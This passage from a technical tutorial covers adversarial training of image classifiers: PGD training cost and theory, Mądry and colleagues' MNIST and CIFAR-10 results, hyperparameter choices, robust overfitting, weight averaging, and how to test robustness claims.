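| Standard | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seven-step PGD (CIFAR-10) | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Forty-step PGD (MNIST) | 40 | 1 | 41 |

Measured training times are a little lower than this count implies. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report 780 minutes for standard training of a wide CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training, 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, PGD training took 2.5 times as long as standard training with two steps and 6.4 times as long with seven. One likely reason is that the backward passes used to perturb the images can skip computing gradients for the weights.

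The count is for a single batch. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats K + 1 as a minimum for training as a whole, since adversarial training may also need more epochs. The finished network runs at the same speed as any other network of its size. At first, most groups lacked the computing power for the extra passes on ImageNet. Shafahi's group noted that one team had used 53 graphics cards for adversarial training on that dataset and another had used 128.

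Using fewer PGD steps saves time but weakens the attack used in training. According to *FreeLB* (2019), Qin and colleagues found that training with few steps produces a network that has a highly non-linear loss and is easily broken by stronger attacks.

### Why the update can treat the altered image as fixed

The weight update in step 7 holds the altered images fixed. But the worst change depends on the weights, so it shifts as soon as they do. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, gives the conditions under which the update can ignore this shift. Write the worst-case loss on one image as

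φ(θ) = max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y).

If exactly one change δ* reaches this maximum, then under conditions discussed below

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed.

So the defender can find the worst change first, then compute an ordinary gradient for the weights at that altered image.

A one-weight example shows why this works. Suppose the loss is θδ − δ²/2, where θ is the weight and the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.5, the worst change is δ = 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.125. Raising θ to 0.51 with δ still at 0.5 increases the loss to 0.13. If the attacker then readjusts to δ = 0.51, the loss rises by only another 0.00005, to 0.13005. Almost all of the increase comes from the change in the weight, because the loss is nearly flat in δ around its maximum.

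The theorem requires a loss whose gradient varies continuously. Neural networks usually contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) and so have a kink at zero. Many also use max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers and has kinks where two of them tie. Mądry and colleagues argued that these kinks take up so little of the space that training practically never lands on one.

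PGD also doesn't find the exact maximum, because it climbs to a local peak and the perturbation set may contain a higher one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) therefore says that the theorem does not strictly apply, though it reports good results in practice. Mądry's group offered a partial answer by applying the theorem to a smaller region around the peak, in which that peak is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss against an attacker confined to that region, but it may not lower a higher peak outside it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a peak far below the true maximum can send the weight update in a misleading direction, and that in practice people usually stop the attack early.

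A subtler problem arises when several changes to the input tie for the highest loss. A corollary in the appendix to Mądry's paper says that a small step in the direction given by any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed with a counterexample that this is false. Cevher gives a very short version in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, all values of δ tie because each gives a loss of zero. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient for the weight is 1 and the update lowers θ, say to −0.1. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss has risen from 0 to 0.1. A smaller step would also raise it.

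The error in the proof is the inference that, because moving the weights along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, moving them the opposite way must lower it. This is true on a smooth slope, but at a kink, such as the bottom of |θ|, the loss rises in both directions.

Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near-ties can cause the same problem. In the example, a step of 0.1 from θ = 0.01 overshoots to −0.09 and raises the worst-case loss from 0.01 to 0.09. Cevher reports that PGD runs from different starting points typically produce clearly different changes to the same image, with similar losses.

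Latorre's group proposed a different update based on a correct reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a common technique that rescales values inside the network), and the group wrote that current theory could not explain why. The case for the usual update is therefore mainly empirical. In Mądry's experiments, the loss on PGD-altered training images fell steadily during training.

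### How close PGD comes to the maximum

The loss of a neural network has many peaks within the perturbation set, so Mądry's group tested whether PGD gets stuck on low ones by running it repeatedly from random starting points. In 20 runs on the same image, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off at similar values. They then ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of five example images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, for both standardly and adversarially trained networks, and were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

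The PGD runs ended at different local maxima of the loss. Their endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the perturbations pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss had many separate maxima of similar height, so it mattered little which one PGD reached.

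Mądry's group conjectured that PGD is close to the best possible first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If so, a network that resists PGD should also resist other first-order attacks. The group compared this limit on the attacker to the common assumption in cryptography that an attacker has only a realistic amount of computing time.

The experiments make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the set of allowed perturbations for a CIFAR-10 image has about 10⁹²⁵ corners, where every value has changed by the full 8/255. Even 100,000 runs can therefore miss a narrow peak in the loss. An attack that doesn't follow this gradient, or that maximizes a different loss, might find one.

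Similar losses also don't guarantee the same answers, because near the decision boundary a small difference in loss can separate a right answer from a wrong one. The group's public leaderboard for its MNIST network, *mnist challenge*, lists 92.52% accuracy under one run of 100-step PGD. When the attack is run from 50 random starts and an image counts as an error if any run fools the network, accuracy falls to 89.62%. The single run missed changes that would have worked on about 3% of the test images. Restarts mattered much less on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues retested Mądry's network there and measured 45.8% accuracy under one run of 20-step PGD, 45.5% with ten starts, and 45.3% with 100 steps instead of 20.

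Even the allowed change that exactly maximises the loss might not make the network answer wrongly. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, shown here with ten labels. One allowed change lowers the correct label's probability to 11% and leaves just under 10% for each of the others, so the network still answers correctly, with a loss of 2.2. Another change gives the correct label 49% and a single wrong label 51%, which causes an error with a loss of only 0.7. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first change, which doesn't cause an error.

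Robey's group recommends that the attacker maximise the margin, the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. A positive margin always means a wrong answer, so an exact search for the largest margin finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. The attacker must run a separate search for each wrong label, nine on CIFAR-10. The defender should still minimise cross-entropy, because a low cross-entropy implies a correct answer. Training this way gave about the same robustness as standard adversarial training, so the mismatch between loss and error was probably not the main limit on the older method's robustness.

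### Larger networks

A network trained against PGD has a harder task than one trained in the standard way, because it must give the correct label throughout the region around each training image, not just at the image itself. A simple boundary that separates two groups of points may still cut through the regions around them, in which case the network needs a more complicated boundary.

Mądry's group tested the effect of network size by training MNIST networks of increasing size at ε = 0.3. The smallest had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The first layer had two filters and the second had four, and they were followed by a layer of 64 units. Each larger network had twice as many filters and units as the one before. With PGD training, small networks gave every image the same label, although standard training could make them accurate. Larger networks had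 lower loss on PGD-altered images.

The collapse to one label makes sense as a solution to the min–max problem. A network that ignores the image and gives each of ten labels a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, and no attack can raise it. If a small network's worst-case loss is above 2.3 however it uses the image, ignoring the image is the better solution, even though it means getting about 90% of unaltered digits wrong.

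On CIFAR-10, the group compared a residual network, a common type of image classifier, with a version that had layers ten times as wide:

| Network and training attack | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

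Widening the FGSM-trained network did not improve its accuracy against PGD. Both the narrow and wide versions classified FGSM-altered images better than unaltered ones, which is a sign of label leaking. With PGD training, the wider network gained 2.1 points of robust accuracy and 7.9 points of standard accuracy. Under standard training, the same widening raised standard accuracy by only 2.5 points, to 95.2%. In this comparison, the extra width mostly reduced the additional mistakes that PGD-trained networks make on unaltered images.

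Mądry's results also differed from those of Kurakin and colleagues, who had trained on multi-step examples on ImageNet and gained no robustness from it. Both groups found that larger networks helped. The studies used different datasets, networks and training mixtures, so comparing them doesn't show which of these explains the different results.

### The 2017–2018 results

For their main MNIST experiment, Mądry's group used a network with 32 and 64 filters in its two convolutional layers and 1,024 units in the next layer. They trained it at ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, with 40 PGD steps of 0.01. After standard training, the same network got 99.2% of unaltered images right but only 6.4% under FGSM. After PGD training, the results were:

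| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The measured robust error therefore more than doubled, from 4.4% to 10.7%, between the weakest and strongest attacks in the table. The group also made adversarial examples on a second network, trained the same way from different random weights, and tested them on the first. The first network's accuracy under the strongest of these transfer attacks was 95.7%.

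The trained weights show how the network achieved this. Only three of the 32 first-layer filters were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(ax − b) for constants a and b, so its output is zero until a pixel is bright enough. This suits MNIST because most pixels are close to 0 or 1. At ε = 0.3, a blank pixel can rise no higher than 0.3 and a fully inked one can fall no lower than 0.7, so a threshold between these values separates them under every allowed change. Colour photographs have many intermediate values, so thresholding can't remove most of an attacker's changes to them.

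The thresholds alone were not enough to resist attack, however. When the group built similar features by hand into networks without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image. The adversarially trained networks also had unusual settings in their last layer, which made them less likely to predict some digits than others. The group suggested that images of those digits are especially easy to attack.

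On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the wide network's accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under the 20-step attack. Transfer attacks, which don't require access to the network's weights, were weaker. Accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples made on a second PGD-trained network and 86.0% on examples made on a network trained without adversarial examples.

Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". They published their code and networks and invited others to attack the networks, so later work on both attacks and defences started from these figures.

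### What a solution would guarantee

The min–max formula guarantees robustness only on images whose exact worst-case loss is small enough. For cross-entropy, a worst-case loss below 0.69 is enough, because the correct label then keeps a probability above 50% under every allowed change to the image.

The loss that PGD finds during training may be below the true worst case, because PGD can stop at a lower peak. Individual images can also have a high loss even when the average is low. And training lowers the loss on training images, while an attacker will choose new ones, so the robust error on new images must still be measured even if the training problem is solved perfectly. On CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the wide network on more than half of the test images, so the worst-case loss was not small for most of them.

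There is also no proof that alternating between attacks and weight updates reaches the best weights. In *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) proved convergence for a related method that updates the weights and the image changes together. Their proof assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped (convex) in the weights and dome-shaped (strictly concave) in the image changes. They acknowledge that deep networks satisfy neither assumption. The second assumption implies that the loss has a single peak for each image, which Mądry's experiments contradict.

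Better attacks alone might not solve this problem. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a simplified game in which the attacker and the defender take turns making the best possible reply to the other's last move. They proved that this process may never converge, even when the classifier is linear. Yet the game has a single equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust. Mądry's method makes a small weight update after each attack rather than a complete best reply, so the proof doesn't show that it must fail in the same way.

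### Larger changes and other norms

The training loss covers only the chosen perturbation set, so a low loss doesn't guarantee robustness to changes outside it. Mądry's group attacked the trained networks with values of ε not used in training. At smaller values, accuracy was the same or higher, since a smaller set gives the attacker fewer options. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3, probably because of the threshold filters. A filter with a threshold of 0.35, for example, doesn't respond to changes to a blank pixel up to that size, but an attacker who can make larger changes can activate it all over the image.

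An ℓ2 limit allows some changes that an ℓ∞ limit forbids. With ε = 4.5 on MNIST, an attacker can change all 784 pixels by about 0.16 each, which is within the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. The attacker can instead turn 20 pixels completely from black to white, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, so the network was not trained on such changes. The group reported that the MNIST network kept fairly good accuracy under ℓ2 PGD attacks even at ε = 4.5, where the altered digits could also confuse people.

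That result may overstate the network's resistance to ℓ2 attacks, because the same filters can cause a form of gradient masking. A filter's output stays at zero below its threshold, so a small change to a blank pixel may have no effect on the loss. The gradient for that pixel is then zero, and PGD cannot use it to find a larger change that would help the attack.

Sharma and Chen, in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the MNIST network without the ℓ∞ limit. They used the elastic-net attack, which favours a small ℓ1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) and so can change a few pixels a lot. It produced adversarial examples that transferred to the network, often with individual pixel changes far larger than those used in its PGD training.

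## Choosing the settings and deciding when to stop training

PGD training has many settings to choose, and some of them change the result more than a new training method does. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained one CIFAR-10 network with three commonly used values of weight decay, and its robust accuracy ranged from 46.4% to 52.2%.

Many of the other controlled comparisons come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, for which Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 networks. Ten runs of their CIFAR-10 baseline gave a robust accuracy of 50.8% ± 0.2 and a standard accuracy of 84.9% ± 1.2. For most other settings, they report the better of two runs. A one-point difference is therefore probably real in robust accuracy but may be chance in standard accuracy.

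Many bad choices show up in the learning curves, which plot standard and robust error on training and held-out images after each epoch.

### The norm and ε

The norm and ε should match the attacks the network has to withstand, or the usual benchmark limits if the aim is to compare it with published results.

The training ε can be slightly larger than the test ε. When Gowal's group raised it from 8/255 to 9.6/255, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 50.8% to 51.8%, while standard accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.6%. Standard accuracy was even lower, at 82.1%, for an intermediate value of 8.8/255, so it is uncertain exactly how much standard accuracy is lost by raising ε.

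If ε is far too large for the network, the training loss stays near 2.3 and the network gives every image the same label, as Mądry's smallest MNIST networks did. If ε is too small, robust error is low at the training ε but much higher at the test ε. Some groups raise ε gradually from zero at the start of training. Pang and colleagues tried this over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs, and robust accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points.

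### The number and size of attack steps

Gowal and colleagues varied the number of steps on CIFAR-10 and tested every network with the same strong mixture of attacks:

| Training attack | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 10/255 | 70.3% | 33.5% |
| 2 steps of 5/255 | 87.8% | 47.8% |
| 4 steps of 2.5/255 | 88.0% | 47.9% |
| 8 steps of 1.8/255 | 86.3% | 50.1% |
| 10 steps of 1.8/255 | 84.9% | 50.8% |
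| 16 steps of 1.8/255 | 85.9% | 51.3% |

Going from two steps to ten raised robust accuracy by 3 points and lowered standard accuracy by about as much. Going from ten to sixteen raised robust accuracy by another half a point but took about 55% more computation per batch. The one-step network did badly on both kinds of accuracy, probably because catastrophic overfitting left only an early, half-trained version worth keeping.

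The steps must be long enough to cross much of the perturbation set. Ten steps of 0.5/255 cover only 5/255, so they can't reach the edge from a start near the middle. Very long steps overshoot peaks in the loss, as FGSM does. In all of these runs, the steps added up to at least 1.25ε. Ten steps of 2/255 is a common choice.

A large drop in accuracy under a longer or different attack suggests that the training attack was too weak. Pang's group tested a shortcut that ends the PGD steps early on some images. On ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, the shortcut raised standard accuracy from 82.5% to 86.5%. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points under ten-step PGD, but by 1.9 points under AutoAttack.

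The loss that the attack maximises also matters. Gowal's group tried generating training examples with the margin instead of cross-entropy. Accuracy rose from 53.9% to 54.7% under 40-step PGD but fell from 50.8% to 48.8% under their stronger attacks, which they took as a sign of gradient masking. Robey's group later recommended the margin, with an attack that searches separately for each wrong label. Gowal's group didn't test that version, so their result doesn't rule it out.

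### Network size

Larger networks usually lower both standard and robust error. Most CIFAR-10 studies use wide residual networks, whose names give their depth and width. For example, WRN-28-10 has 28 layers, each ten times the basic width.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 84.9% | 50.8% |
| WRN-28-20 | 86.9% | 51.8% |
| WRN-46-15 | 86.7% | 52.7% |
| WRN-46-20 | 87.2% | 53.2% |

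Gowal's group took about five hours to train each of WRN-28-20 and WRN-46-15, compared with an hour and a half for WRN-28-10. Since the two larger networks took about the same time, the deeper one, WRN-46-15, was the better choice. A network that is too small has high robust error even on its training images.

Changes inside the layers matter less. Replacing ReLU with Swish, a smooth function of similar shape, raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points. Pang and colleagues found that smooth activation functions help small networks more than large ones.

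### Weight decay

By keeping the weights small, weight decay discourages the network from fitting its training images too closely. Pang's group tested three values on WRN-34-10:

| Weight decay | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Standard accuracy hardly changed, so someone who tunes weight decay only on unaltered images would see no reason to prefer the highest value. Mądry's group had used 0.0002. The 21 earlier methods that Pang's group listed were split among the same three values, so some of the published differences between methods may be due to weight decay.

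With too little weight decay, the network learns faster at first, but its robust error on test images begins to rise sooner. Far too much weight decay leaves training and test error almost equal, but both high. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports this effect for weight decay well above the usual range.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance. In training mode, it computes these from the current batch and updates a stored running average of each. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored averages, as the finished network will.

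Batch normalization runs in training mode during the weight update, but it can run in either training or evaluation mode during the attack. In training mode, every PGD step adds the statistics of intermediate adversarial images to the running average, so the average no longer describes the images used to train the weights. Pang and colleagues compared the two modes on six architectures. Using evaluation mode for the attack raised standard accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points in either direction.

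Evaluation mode is one of the few settings that can lower standard error with almost no loss of robustness. But in a WRN-34-10 that also used a smooth activation function and slightly softened labels, it left standard accuracy unchanged and lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 points.

### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The usual schedule starts at 0.1 and divides the rate by ten at one or two fixed epochs. Gowal's group compared this stepwise schedule with two smooth ones, and robust accuracy was 50.8% with the stepwise schedule, 47.5% with a cosine curve and 47.7% with an exponential decay. The stepwise schedule's advantage may depend on the other settings, because the cosine schedule was 0.2 points better for a much larger network with weight averaging and extra data.

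Rice's group also got the best results from a stepwise learning rate schedule. Their ResNet-18 had a robust error of 46.7% with a starting rate of 0.1, 48.7% with 0.3, and 51.0% with 0.5.

The learning rate should change with the batch size. When Pang's group increased the batch from 128 images to 512 on WRN-34-10 and left the learning rate at 0.1, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 56.6% to 50.2%. When they also multiplied the rate by four, accuracy recovered to 55.5%. In their comparison of optimisers, robust accuracy was about 4 points lower with Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step for each weight, than with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum.

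### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, running for longer rarely does much harm, and many practitioners train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues found that it can do significant harm in adversarial training. They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment with a wide residual network and ten-step PGD, training for 200 epochs and dividing the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150.

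Shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, robust error on the test images fell to 43.2%. It then rose for most of the remaining epochs and ended at 51.4%. Robust error on the training images kept falling throughout. They called this robust overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and ε | Best robust error | Final robust error | Standard error at the best point | Final standard error |
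|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. For ImageNet, the group continued training a published network. Its error varied widely between epochs, so the last row is less precise than the others.

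On CIFAR-10, the extra epochs lowered standard error by half a point, but robust error rose by 8.2 points, so someone monitoring only standard error would have kept training.

Detecting robust overfitting requires attacking new images, because the network still resists attacks on its training images. After catastrophic overfitting, a stronger attack succeeds even on the training images.

Larger networks don't prevent this overfitting. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the best robust error during training to 41.8%, but the error rose to 48.8% by the end. Rice's group also tried stronger penalties on the weights, cutout (which hides a random patch of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images). At the end of training, none of these beat the 46.9% robust error of a ResNet-18 stopped early, though cutout came closest at 48.8%. Only extra data combined with early stopping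 clearly improved on early stopping alone.

### How much early stopping explains

TRADES, a 2019 method with a different training loss, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, which researchers saw as a large advance on Mądry's method. Rice's group trained the same architecture with ordinary PGD, kept the model from the best epoch and measured 42.3% under the same 20-step attack. TRADES also depended on stopping early, since its robust error rose to 50.6% when the group trained it to the end. The group concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements to PGD training.

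That conclusion goes somewhat too far, because early stopping accounts for most of the apparent advance but not all of it. Pang's group pointed out that Rice's networks also used a weight decay of 0.0005, while the original TRADES used 0.0002, so the comparison changed two things at once. When Gowal and colleagues stopped both methods early with the same settings, TRADES was 1.1 points more robust and 2.1 points less accurate on unaltered images.

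### The stopping rule

Choosing the best epoch by its error on the test images makes the result look better than it is, because the test images have then helped to select the network. Rice's group avoided this by holding out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The network that did best on these had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best epoch in hindsight. In practice:

1. Before training, set aside at least 1,000 training images as a validation set and never train on them.
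2. After each epoch, attack the validation images with PGD, using the current weights.
3. If the robust error is the lowest so far, save the weights as a checkpoint.
4. Continue past the first drop in the learning rate until the robust error has clearly started to rise.
5. Test the saved checkpoint once on the test images, with a stronger attack.

With 1,000 images and a robust error near 50%, the measured error has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect a rise of 8 points but too large to rank two neighbouring epochs. The lowest validation error is also partly due to chance, which is another reason to report the test error.

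The validation attack should be stronger than the training attack. Gowal's group used a 40-step attack on 1,024 images. Attacking 1,000 images with 40 steps makes an epoch of ten-step PGD training about 7% longer. Even PGD can overestimate robustness when a training method causes gradient masking. One of the group's networks, trained with a modified loss, had 71.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.6% under stronger attacks.

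### Weight averaging

Weight averaging makes the choice of epoch less delicate. Alongside the weights θ, the program keeps a second set θ′ and changes it after every update:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ.

Training updates θ, but the user tests and keeps the averaged weights θ′. The constant τ sets how far back the average reaches, roughly 1/(1 − τ) updates. With τ = 0.9975, that is 400 updates, or about one epoch of CIFAR-10 with batches of 128.

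In Gowal's experiments, this value raised robust accuracy from 50.8% to 52.3% and left standard accuracy at 84.9%. Setting τ = 0.95, which averages only about 20 updates, gave no gain. An average that reaches too far back includes weights from before the network had learned enough. In the runs with extra data and larger batches, τ = 0.999 lowered robust accuracy by 1.3 points.

The averaged network also stayed close to its best robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, so stopping at a slightly wrong epoch lowered robust accuracy less. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) describes an older form of the technique, which adds the weights to a running mean only at the end of each epoch and puts that mean into the network when training ends. Averaging requires memory for a second copy of the weights but no extra gradients.

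### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi's "free" method uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the altered images. It repeats this m times on each batch before moving to the next.

If training runs for 1/m as many epochs, it makes the same total number of passes as standard training, which is where the name comes from. However, each image step uses a gradient from weights that have already changed by the next step. A small m gives the attack few steps on each batch, while a large m makes the network update many times in a row on the same few images.

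Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 in three ways, all with a weight decay of 0.0005. The passes in the table are a simple count from their settings:

| Method | Pairs of passes per image | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM, 15 epochs | 30 | 82.9% | 44.1% |
| Free, m = 4, 24 epochs | 96 | 88.2% | 45.7% |
| Ten-step PGD, 110 epochs | 1,210 | 86.1% | 52.2% |

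Free training needed about a thirteenth as many passes as PGD training. Its robust accuracy was 6.5 points lower, and its standard accuracy was 2.1 points higher. The two methods also used different learning-rate schedules, so the shared gradients may not explain all of the lost robustness. Free training makes sense for trial runs, or when full PGD training isn't feasible.

### Starting from a pretrained model

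Many image classifiers now start from a network already trained on a large dataset. Adversarial fine-tuning trains such a network further on adversarial examples. Updating all the weights of a large network takes a lot of memory, so some methods train only a small number of weights. LoRA, the best known of these, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* proposes to train a small part of the original weights instead. The method, called SAFT, runs one epoch of adversarial training and adds up the size of each weight's gradient. It then selects the 5% of weights with the largest totals from the network's main layers and freezes everything else. The experiments used three transformers (ViT-B, ViT-S and Swin-B), a type of network that divides an image into patches and compares them with each other. All three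 had been through pretraining on ImageNet. The results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 were:

| Network | Method | Weights trained | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | All weights | 85.2 million | 85.0% | 41.2% |
| ViT-B | LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.5% | 38.6% |
| ViT-B | SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| ViT-S | All weights | 21.4 million | 83.1% | 40.5% |
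| ViT-S | LoRA | 1.1 million | 75.6% | 35.0% |
| ViT-S | SAFT | 0.8 million | 78.1% | 38.5% |
| Swin-B | All weights | 85.9 million | 72.0% | 35.9% |
| Swin-B | LoRA | 5.9 million | 67.3% | 29.9% |
| Swin-B | SAFT | 4.1 million | 67.4% | 33.2% |

SAFT had higher robust accuracy than LoRA on every network while training fewer weights. It was slightly more robust than full fine-tuning on ViT-B, but 2.1 points less robust on ViT-S and 2.7 points less robust on Swin-B.

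SAFT reduced standard accuracy more than full fine-tuning did, even though it freezes some of the weights. ViT-B classified 96.3% of unaltered images correctly before adversarial training. Full fine-tuning lowered that by 11.2 points and SAFT by 13.7. On the other two networks, SAFT lowered accuracy by almost 5 points more than full fine-tuning did.

The choice of weights to train matters. Training a random 5% of ViT-B's weights gave 52.3% standard accuracy and 11.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 82.6% and 44.4% for SAFT. SAFT reduced peak memory from 6.6 to 5.6 GiB, but training time stayed at about 4.8 hours because the method still computes gradients for all the weights.

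Starting from a pretrained model doesn't guarantee a more robust classifier. Pang's WRN-34-10, trained on CIFAR-10 alone, had 52.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11 points more than the fully fine-tuned ViT-B. The architectures and settings differ too much to say why. For example, the fine-tuning runs used a weight decay of 0.0001, which did worst in Pang's tests on a different type of network.

### A configuration for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255

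These settings are a reasonable starting point for training from scratch:

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, colour values kept in their valid range |
| Training attack | random start, then 10 PGD steps of 2/255 on the cross-entropy loss |
| Network | WRN-34-10, or ResNet-18 for trial runs |
| Batch normalisation | evaluation mode during the attack, training mode for the weight update |
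| Optimiser | SGD with momentum 0.9, batches of 128 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by 10 after epochs 100 and 105, ending at epoch 110 |
| Ordinary image changes | random shifts of up to 4 pixels and horizontal flips |
| Weight averaging | τ = 0.9975, after every update |
| Stopping | 1,000 validation images, 40-step PGD after each epoch, keep the averaged weights with the lowest robust error |

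With nearly the same settings but no weight averaging, Pang's group measured 87.4% standard accuracy and 51.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. Averaging may add about a percentage point of robust accuracy, though gains from separate settings often don't fully add up. Measuring how much adversarial training raises standard error also requires a WRN-34-10 trained with standard training on the same 49,000 images. Standard accuracy varies so much between runs that both networks are worth training several times.

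When a run goes wrong, the learning curves usually narrow down the cause:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss stays near 2.3 and every image gets the same label | ε too large, or network too small | Check that ε and the images use the same scale, then try a larger network |
| Low robust error under the training attack, much higher under a longer one | Training attack too weak, or gradient masking | Use more and smaller steps, and return to a checkpoint from before the gap opened |
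| Robust error keeps falling on training images but rises on validation images | Robust overfitting | Keep the best checkpoint, and check that weight decay is not too low |
| Training and validation errors nearly equal, both high | Too much weight decay, or network too small | Lower the weight decay, then enlarge the network |
| Robust error jumps up and down between epochs | Learning rate too high, or too few validation images | Lower the rate, average the weights, or hold out more images |
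| Robust error as expected, standard error a point or two too high | Batch statistics from half-finished attacks, or chance | Run the attack in evaluation mode, and repeat the run |

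## Testing the result, and why this became the default defence

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups attacked published defences with stronger methods than the original papers had used. Many of those defences lost most of their claimed robustness, while Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lost about two points. This is the main reason PGD training became the default.

### How to test a robustness claim

A proper test assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the weights and every step that the defence adds before or after the network. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows how it draws them but not which ones will come up. The tester then works through these steps:

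1. Attack the complete defence with PGD, using more steps than training did and several random starts.
2. Repeat the attack with at least one other loss.
3. Run an attack that uses no gradients.
4. Study how the defence works and design an attack for it.
5. Count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it.

The number of steps in an attack is a poor guide to its strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps on the Mądry and TRADES networks, with seven step sizes. The loss levelled off early in most runs, and it always stayed below the loss reached with a better rule for choosing the step size.

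Changing the loss that the attack maximises often matters more than improving its step rule. Across 43 published networks, average accuracy under the best version of ordinary PGD was 54.8% when it maximised cross-entropy and 50.4% when it maximised the margin. Improving the step rule but keeping cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 54.0%.

Cross-entropy can fail as the attack's loss when a network is very confident. If a network gives three labels scores of 10, 6 and 2, and the first label is correct, the loss is about 0.02 and its gradient is still usable. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the network's answer to any image, but it brings the probability of the correct label so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient then becomes exactly zero, which gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. Croce and Hein found almost this situation in a published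 CIFAR-10 network, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

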